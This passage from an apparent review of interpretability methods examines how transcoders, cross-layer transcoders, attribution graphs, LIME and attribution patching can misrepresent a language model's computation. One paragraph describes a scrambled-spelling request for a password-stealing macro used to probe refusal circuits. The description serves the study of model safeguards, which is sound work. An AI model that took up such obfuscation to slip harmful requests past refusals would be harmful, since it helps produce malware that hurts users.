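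Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3 with the full transcoder, about 0.3 with neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with all the other features together. No surrogate with so few active units could reach 1, so the transcoder was also compared with the MLP itself, reduced to as many of its most active neurons as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, the reduced MLP did as well as the transcoder or better.

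A score of 0.05 is low, but random directions would score about 0.0004, so the other features aren't pure noise. The test can also give low scores to features that accurately reproduce the combined output of many neurons. Suppose $n$ neurons read and write in unrelated directions, but always rise and fall together on real text. One feature could reproduce their combined output exactly, yet its Jacobian would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt n$ with theirs, because the feature ignores input changes that affect one neuron and not the rest. With 400 neurons, the cosine is 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have no way to understand such diffuse combinations.

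They also built a replacement model directly from neurons, by keeping the most active ones in each MLP and passing the result through a trained linear map. It had lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoders did, but substantially higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison wasn't quite even, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, which a transcoder's usual losses don't include. Without a trained correction, neurons had high KL divergence and an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B. Dunefsky and colleagues, who also used no correction, found that transcoder features recovered more of a behaviour than the same number of neurons, up to about 24 features.

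A comparison between two transcoders supports the conclusion better. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, FVU rose from 0.195 to 0.209, but KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16. The transcoder that reconstructed the layer less well was the better replacement for it. (If neurons are this useful, researchers may not need transcoders at all, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give further reasons to think.)

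Surrogates can replace one mechanism with another even when trained without a sparsity loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary MLPs to imitate one of Gemma's. A student with the same number of neurons could have copied the original perfectly, but it matched only 73% of the original's neurons, even though its FVU was 0.023. A student with a quarter as many neurons matched 6%. One neuron it failed to copy responds to opening brackets. The student compensated with several punctuation neurons that write in other directions, including one for em dashes that could supply the missing signal by itself.

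### A second training run

Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. If a feature describes something in the original model, a run with another seed should find it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a list of what the model uses.

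Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A feature counted as recurring if the second run had one with a similar encoder and decoder. (TopK transcoders are those that keep only a fixed number of the most active features.)

| Transcoder | Features | Neuron features | Recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 |
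| TopK | 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 13,000 | 67,000 |

Around 90% of the neuron features in the TopK transcoders recurred across seeds. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features. In the largest one, 98% of the features didn't recur, and these accounted for 86% of all activations. Most nodes in a graph built from that transcoder would be different if it had been trained with another seed.

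At least 54,000 of the JumpReLU transcoder's recurring features, however, aren't neuron features, so the claim that only neuron features are stable doesn't hold for this transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they haven't explained these features. This is a large gap in their argument, since most of the 13 public transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

Their evidence about initialization has the same weakness. In a TopK transcoder, features that matched a neuron ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the encoders of the other features kept a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. Training apparently put little pressure on many of these other features to move. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

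A readable label is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the original model, because a feature that stays near its random start can still look meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, forced the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting vectors. The resulting features scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and worked equally well for editing the model's behaviour. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

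But failure to recur doesn't prove that a feature is an invention, because two training runs can describe the same space accurately with different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Features that almost never recurred had little individual effect on the model's predictions, and many responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Yet as a group they covered much the same directions in every run. In artificial data, such groups could recover the region that a set of true features occupied without recovering the features themselves.

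This defence works better for sparse autoencoders than for attribution graphs, whose nodes and edges depend on individual features. Two runs that divide the same region differently will produce different graphs of the same computation.

### Artefacts or real concepts

Some features that match no neuron seem to represent real concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate. Three relevant neurons were active in layer 22, but none was specific to red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to words that sound like "red" or "ted". A TopK transcoder had two features that were most active only on "red" and matched none of the three neurons. A mixture of four neurons' output directions reproduced the two features' decoders with cosines of 0.85 and 0.78, so these features probably describe a combination that the original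 model computes.

With a transcoder from Google's Gemma Scope collection, the graph for the same prompt contained only features related to the three neurons, and one of those features still mixed "red" and "transparent". So whether the explanation contains a "red" node depends on the choice of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents "red" as a unit.

Bigrams, pairs of adjacent words such as "social security", are a harder case. For each of 1,500 bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the Gemma Scope feature that detected it best. In 76% of cases, the text on which that feature was most active contained the bigram. For neurons, the figure was close to 0%. Single neurons could still very accurately distinguish texts with the bigram from similar texts without it.

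Common bigrams meet both of Olah's conditions. They recur constantly, and representing "social security" with a single feature is sparser than using one feature for each word. The match rate also depends on how the transcoder was trained. For the same model, Qwen 3 4B, it was 2.6% with a plain TopK transcoder and 21.7% with one whose training also required smaller subsets of its features to reconstruct the output. The bigram features may still reflect the original model, since treating common phrases as units would be useful to a language model, but their presence in a transcoder doesn't show that the original model treats phrases this way.

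Transcoders can also recover real features that don't correspond to single neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this with a student network that packs the neurons of a known teacher network into its own. One student neuron mixes four unrelated teacher neurons, including one for parts of the body and one for expressions of time. A transcoder's features matched the teacher's neurons better than a sparse autoencoder's did, and its reconstruction error was about a quarter as large.

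### The addition circuit

Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because Feucht and colleagues (2026) had already traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Each neuron responds to numbers at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5, 10 or 100, which is very different from a lookup table.

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. They found 87 in the largest public one. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and showed similar patterns across pairs of numbers, so here the transcoder reproduced the original model's mechanism. The other 24 matched poorly, and only 10 of them were active on the addition prompts. Removing the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute them to incomplete training.

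The results of removing larger groups don't fit that explanation well. The model still got 75.2% of additions right without the 63 close matches, but only 30.6% without all 87. (The paper's main text attributes the drop to 30.6% to removing neuron features alone, but its detailed account gives that figure for all 87.) If both numbers are right, removing the 24 supposed artefacts lowers accuracy by about 45 percentage points once the others are gone. They may carry a redundant copy of the signal, which removing them alone wouldn't reveal.

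This was one of the few places where the study intervened on the original model. Its general claims about faithfulness rest on Jacobians, which describe only infinitely small changes. A JumpReLU feature just below its threshold contributes nothing to the Jacobian, even though a small increase in its input would switch it on. The study could therefore have missed agreement or disagreement in how the two models respond to realistically sized changes. It also covered only base models without mixture-of-experts layers, used mostly English text, and compared only two seeds for each transcoder.

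There is even less evidence on cross-layer transcoders. In two of them, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the features that least resembled neurons tended to write mostly to later layers. The correlation between resemblance to neurons and writing to later layers ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the connections between layers are unfaithful. But these features could also be summarizing several layers of real computation and skipping the steps in between. Such a feature wouldn't resemble any single neuron either, because an MLP neuron writes only to its own layer's output.

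## When does a surrogate hide a mechanism?

Surrogates can leave out mechanisms as well as invent them. An attribution graph may fail to explain a step because the method treats that step as fixed, or because the transcoder has no features for it. In both cases, a careful reader can often tell that something is missing. A cross-layer transcoder can also skip a step and still reproduce every layer's output, in which case the graph looks complete.

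### Fixed attention

How much an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) draws on an earlier position depends on a score for that pair of positions,

$$s_{qk}=x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the receiving position, $x_k$ is the stream at the position that may supply information, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The local replacement model fixes the attention patterns, so a graph built on it ignores these scores.

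On some prompts, the attention scores contain nearly everything worth explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". Their graph connects the "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the "Sally" output, but it doesn't show why Claude repeated that word rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting". The graph omits induction, a mechanism that researchers already knew from much smaller models, in which an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. Older methods could find this mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own might count as a regression here.

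The graph for a multiple-choice question had the same problem. The question was when World War II ended, and the options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude chose B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B among the options but did not show how Claude knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features affected Claude's answer. The researchers could only guess how attention used the features.

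A word that acts mainly through attention can also look irrelevant. When a model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG" (the prompt already supplied the N), "National" had very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mostly affected where the model attended.

In a follow-up, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained the scores as well. If the two residual streams are sums of features, $x_q\approx\sum_i a_iu_i$ and $x_k\approx\sum_j b_jv_j$, the score splits into a contribution from every pair of features:

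$$s_{qk}\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j.$$

(The full version also has terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct.)

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms showed two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend from a first name back to a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in these heads' attention scores, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

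They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, experiments that freeze attention can make a head look more necessary than it is.

In another of their examples, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back to features on the word "banana", but nothing about those features explained why the answers differed. The difference lay in which heads carried the information. One set of heads attends when the colour and the fruit match, and another when they clash. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the features that these heads use for their scores, Claude's answer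 changed to "No". They had expected Claude to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the question, but found no clear evidence of this. An ordinary attribution graph adds up the effects of all heads in each edge, so it can't distinguish the two sets.

The method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied. It also explains attention scores one pair of positions at a time, although how much a head attends to one position depends on its scores for the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered its score for another word, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

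*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes training the model further until its attention becomes sparse. In the resulting version of GPT-2, accounting for 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary version. This makes attention much easier to trace, but for anyone who wants to explain the ordinary GPT-2, the retrained model is a surrogate. Mazur and colleagues left attention fixed in their graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, and call explaining attention a separate, harder problem.

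### Error nodes

Even after Kamath and colleagues explained attention in the multiple-choice circuit, the circuit was incomplete. They traced the "correct answer" features back to features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but error nodes hid how information from the question reached the right option.

Tracing failed more completely on the scrambled request that Ameisen and colleagues studied. The request was for an office macro that steals passwords, written in text like "TAhT SEaRChEs fOS", and the model refused it. Features related to refusal were active where the answer begins, but the trace back from them ended at the error nodes on the scrambled words. The graph therefore doesn't show whether the model deciphered the request and recognized malware, recognized the scrambling as a common trick, or reacted to the strange spelling alone. In either of the last two cases, it would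 probably also refuse a harmless request in the same style.

People who test a model's safeguards routinely use strange prompts like this, so the method is weakest on some of the inputs they most need to understand.

Error nodes also take up much of the graph on ordinary text. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts. The best had an average replacement score of 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Reconstruction was worst in the middle of the network. When every layer had the same number of active features, more than 40% of the variance was unexplained in layers 15 to 19 of 36, compared with under 4% in the last layer. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the more abstract features are common in middle layers, so the largest reconstruction errors may occur where the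 model's computation is least obvious.

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the circuits that matter. They tried to reduce the problem by training GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's outputs. The surrogate then predicted the model better, with KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but its features accounted for slightly less of the computation, with the average replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

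A graph can have no errors and still miss a cause, because it normally contains only active features. In Claude, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. If Claude answers a question about a stranger instead of declining, something may have wrongly switched off the "can't answer" features, which would then be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which worked because they already had an idea of what to look for.

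### A two-step circuit that became one step

Cross-layer transcoders can hide a mechanism without leaving an error node or an unexplained edge. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network whose mechanism they had written themselves. It computes the expression

$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d),$$

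where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),&\quad f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),&\quad h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).\end{aligned}$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$ and $f=0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both neurons give 0. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g+h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

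$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, its second-layer features were never active, and its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly.

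They could do this because a lookup table needs only one step. For example, the feature

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

is 1 on the input $(1,-1,-1,1)$ and 0 on the other fifteen. Four features like this, one for each combination that makes the expression true, are enough to compute $i$ without ever using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. The trained transcoder worked in much the same way. Eight of its features were in use, of which four detected the true combinations and four detected that one of the XORs was false.

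An attribution graph of this transcoder would show two separate effects of the inputs, one on $e$ to $h$ and one on $i$. In the original, $i$ depends on the inputs only through $e$ to $h$. The following comparison uses the simple four-feature lookup table:

| Inputs $(a,b,c,d)$ | Intervention | $i$ in the original | $i$ in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | None | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,-1,1,1)$ | None | 0 | 0 |
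| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | Erase $e$ to $h$ after the first layer | 0 | 1 |
| $(2,-1,1,1)$ | None | 1 | 0 |

The two agree on all 16 training inputs. They differ when someone intervenes between the layers, and they can also differ on inputs outside the training set. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network. They also trained per-layer transcoders on it, and these kept both steps. The second-layer features read only $e$ to $h$ and were active only when the expression was true.

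### The incentive to skip

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The usual sparsity loss joins these vectors end to end and penalizes the length of the result. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with vectors of length 1, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\cdots+1^2}=\sqrt N.$$

One feature that writes to nine layers therefore incurs a penalty of 3, compared with 9 for nine features that each write to one layer. Adding the ninth decoder vector to an existing feature raises the penalty by only 0.17, while adding a new feature in the ninth layer raises it by 1. (These figures leave out the tanh in the loss, which further lowers the shared feature's relative penalty.) If an early feature can predict what a later layer will write, training therefore favors using that feature to write the later layer's output, whether or not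 the original model computes the result in steps.

TopK transcoders have no penalty on decoder length. The version by Zhuo and colleagues selects the top features across all layers together, ranking them by activation times the length of the joined decoder. Writing to more layers can even help a feature get selected.

The toy expression is small enough for a lookup table to be practical, but a network with one step usually needs many more units than a network with several. With $n$ pairs of inputs instead of two, the original's method needs $2n+1$ neurons, while the table needs $2^n$ features to detect the true combinations. For ten pairs that is 21 against 1,024, and for twenty pairs it is 41 against more than a million. The sparsity loss would still favour the table until the transcoder ran out of features, because it depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist.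 Only one detector would be active on a true input. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for much of what a language model computes, and that this could force a transcoder to keep the intermediate steps.

### Activity and influence by layer

If early features replace later ones, early layers should have more active features than later layers. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which were trained together with the same kind of loss, had a similar number of active features in every layer. The imbalance therefore seems to come from the cross-layer design and not from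 GPT-2.

Results for Qwen3-8B only partly fit this explanation. Zhuo and colleagues let 36 layers freely share 360 active features per token. On average, the third layer received 13.8, far more than its low reconstruction error seemed to require, and the last layer received 0.9. Both results fit Lange and colleagues' account, which Zhuo and colleagues cite. But layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and from layer 5 to layer 27 the allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (correlation 0.85). Late layers lost most of their features, but the middle layers, where many intermediate steps presumably take place, did not.

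Lange and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on the output came from features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, using memorized passages, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet. The cumulative share grew steadily across layers with per-layer transcoders, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the influence came from features in the first two layers.

This result doesn't show whether the surrogate skips a step or harmlessly summarizes several. An edge from a cross-layer feature includes everything the feature writes at later layers. If Gemma computes something early and then merely strengthens it twenty times, the graph will show the whole effect as coming from an early layer. The two transcoders also came from different teams, so they may differ in more than their design.

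### Two stories about the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a standard text distributed with much software, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" there with almost complete certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model had only memorized the text or also used grammar, and they got opposite answers from the two kinds of transcoder.

In the per-layer graph, two important groups of late features together singled out "sell". One promoted the verb in any form, including "sold" and "selling". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. Some direct connections from words specific to the licence also suggested memorization, but in this account memorization only adjusts the result of general mechanisms.

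The cross-layer graph also had a feature that promoted forms of "sell", and another that was active on the commas in this particular list. Both received their input mainly from features in the first two layers, which either identified single tokens or were active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features. Someone with only this graph would conclude that Gemma looks the answer up.

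The two accounts imply different results for a licence that Gemma has never seen, so Lange and colleagues wrote one. The present-tense features were active on it too. Steering them negatively in Gemma made forms such as "publishing" and "licensing" more likely, and on the real licence the same intervention changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers also generated 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of these and in none of 20 control prompts.

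This is good evidence that Gemma has a direction for verb tense that the cross-layer transcoder failed to represent, but weaker evidence that training pushed the transcoder to omit it. No transcoder has a feature for everything, and this one may have missed the present-tense features for an unrelated reason. The features also failed to respond to 9 of the 20 lists, so they may be less general than their label suggests.

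### Could the longer story be the wrong one?

Lange and colleagues concede that the cross-layer graph of the licence may be right. Gemma may use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The memorizing feature in Olah's toy case belonged to an ordinary one-layer transcoder, so a per-layer graph can't be treated as ground truth for judging a cross-layer one. The steering experiment helps because it was run on Gemma itself, but changing the tense by steering along a direction doesn't show that Gemma normally uses that direction to get from the list of verbs to "sell".

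Lange and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to break the connection between an earlier and a later layer for the feature. The behaviour should persist if the two layers contribute to the feature independently, and fail if the later layer needs a result from the earlier one. They ran this test on the toy Boolean network, where the behaviour failed, but report no result from it for the licence.

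Comparing Jacobians would also reveal the shortcut in the toy network. On a true input, the original's second layer responds to changes in $e$ to $h$, while the transcoder's second layer has no active feature to respond. But the Jacobians would also differ if a layer only strengthened an existing feature, since the transcoder would not respond to that layer's input in that case either.

### When collapsing steps is the purpose

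Ameisen and colleagues designed cross-layer transcoders to merge repeated features. The residual stream grows with depth, so anything written early fades unless later layers keep writing it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph included a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Merging these features makes the graph easier to read. It also protects against gaps, because nobody can trace a per-layer path past a feature the transcoder lacks.

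But the same per-layer graph also showed an interaction that was not just repetition. "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and then "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other in turn. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here.

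Lange and colleagues propose a rule for separating the two cases. If an early layer writes in the same direction as a later one, both are probably strengthening the same feature, and merging them loses little. If the directions are mostly unrelated, the early layer has computed an intermediate result, and the graph should keep it. By this rule, a chain of "Copenhagen" features can be merged into one node, but "Denmark" needs its own. But applying the rule requires already knowing about the intermediate result, and a graph that skipped it doesn't show where to look.

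Researchers who only want predictions can reasonably accept a skipped step, as long as the surrogate predicts the original's answers on new inputs. The toy lookup table gets $(2,-1,1,1)$ wrong, but a different shortcut might predict correctly and still misdescribe the original, as with the two sorting programs. An accurate description of the mechanism matters to anyone who wants to edit the model or to know whether it worked out an answer or recalled it.

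The Dallas example came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose training rewards skipping intermediate steps. The "Texas" step is more believable because it appeared despite this bias. The direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" is weaker evidence that Claude takes a shortcut, because the bias could have produced it. (*The Circuits Research Landscape* also reports both routes in Gemma 2 2B.) For the same reason, a cross-layer graph with no intermediate step is poor evidence that the original model has none.

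### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to training, none of which they have tested systematically:

- Penalize the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers costs 9 instead of 3. They consider this the most promising.
- Let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A feature could still skip steps within its range.
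- Penalize large differences in activity between layers, at the risk of forcing features into layers that do very little.
- Reward features whose activations follow those of the original neurons in the same layer.

One researcher has informally tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how activity was spread across layers. This may be because of the tanh in the loss. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, the constant inside the tanh is also 1, and the feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The usual penalty is $\tanh(3)\approx0.995$, and adding the lengths inside the tanh raises it only to $\tanh(9)\approx1$. Nine separate features would have a total penalty of $9\tanh(1)\approx6.9$, about seven times as much. To remove the single feature's advantage, the loss would need a separate tanh for each layer.

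*The Circuits Research Landscape* lists as an open question whether to limit how many layers ahead features can write, mainly to save computing power.

While studying something else, Zhuo and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder that had to keep ten features active in every layer, so it couldn't leave late layers almost empty. This might be a remedy, but they didn't test whether the extra late features recovered any steps skipped by the version that could share 360 features freely across layers. The constrained version had slightly more unexplained variance (27.6% against 27.1%) and a lower replacement score (0.577 against 0.617), so a researcher choosing between the two by these scores would pick the one with more freedom to skip steps.

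## What do linear and low-dimensional surrogates keep of the original?

Transcoders can omit real steps in the original model's computation or add false ones, even with millions of features. Many explanations rely on much simpler surrogates, which keep only a linear approximation of the original model or a few of the directions in which its activity varies.

### A weighted fit around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any classifier. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as positive. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the full review. It then fits a linear model that predicts the rating from the words that remain, by minimizing

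$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the linear surrogate, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight given to copy $z$ of review $x$, and $\Omega$ penalizes surrogates that use many words. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. LIME needs only the original model's outputs, so it also works on closed models.

The surrogate minimizes average error over the neighbourhood, so it can be wrong at any point, including $x$. Suppose the classifier gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" alone −1, and "not" alone or an empty text 0. With all four versions weighted equally, the best-fitting linear model gives "not" a coefficient of 1 and "bad" a coefficient of 0. According to this explanation, "bad" has no effect, although deleting it from "not bad" lowers the score from 1 to 0. *SPEX* (2025) finds that surrogates that include interactions between words are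 significantly more faithful on long inputs than surrogates with one coefficient per word.

The size of the neighbourhood matters too. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports that, for tabular data, LIME draws its samples without regard to $x$ and only then weights them by distance. *s-LIME* (2022) shows that if the weights fall off too quickly, almost all the weight can land on $x$ itself, and the surrogate shrinks to a constant. A constant equal to $f(x)$ has almost no weighted error, but it doesn't show how the features affect the prediction.

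*ContextCite* (2024) extends the method to text generation. It deletes random sets of sources from a language model's prompt and fits a linear model to the effect on the response. It weights every deletion equally, so the linear model must fit prompts missing most of their sources as well as nearly complete ones. *TracLLM* (2025) reports that LIME and ContextCite both perform worse than the best available methods at tracing answers to passages in long prompts.

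### Estimating an intervention from a slope

Researchers who study a model's internals usually want to change an activation instead of the input, and a standard way to do this is activation patching. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a model should answer "Mary". If the prompt instead says that Mary gave the bag, the model should answer "John". The researcher copies one component's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes. This intervenes on the original model, so it needs no surrogate, but it takes a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

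Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once from two ordinary runs and one pass that computes derivatives. Let $a$ be a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that the patch would make to it, and $M$ a score such as the difference between the logits of the two names. The true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

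The surrogate here is the tangent to the original model at one prompt. It has the right value and the right slope at that point, and its error is

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for the whole residual stream. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that people usually want to know what happens if a feature is removed, which is a large change.

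Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the tangent misses important components. The first occurs when attention is saturated. When only one earlier position's score varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the tangent predicts a fall of only 0.02. The second occurs when effects cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the tangent overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

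Nanda considers misses like these worse than false alarms, because researchers can check the highest-scoring components with real patching but will probably never look at the rest.

The errors are often large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found an $R^2$ of 0.27 between the estimated and true effects of individual connections, and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the average error on the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tried adding the second-order term, either once or in five smaller steps along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$.

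| Model and task | Tangent | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In GPT-2, the tangent approximation underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, although its true rank was 7th. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

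The results on facts are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang prove an upper bound on the remaining error that shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so the bound should be 25 times lower with five steps than with one, but the measured error hardly changed. Smooth curvature is therefore probably not the main problem on this task, where the patches came from replacing a word with a random one. The score may instead change abruptly somewhere along the path.

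Averaging attribution patching's estimates over many prompts doesn't necessarily reduce their error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign from one prompt to the next. They could therefore correct for it by measuring some effects exactly on a few prompts, which reduced the error of average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. They caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, in which many components change together.

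### An exact linear map for one prompt

A linear surrogate can also match a language model's output exactly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed this for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method runs the model on a prompt and freezes the attention weights, the divisors used in normalization and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values on that prompt. (The linear edges of an attribution graph depend on similar freezing.) Everything that remains is linear, so the output is

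$$y=\sum_i J_i\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th input token and $J_i$ is a matrix that depends on the whole prompt. The match is exact apart from rounding, with a relative error of about one in a million.

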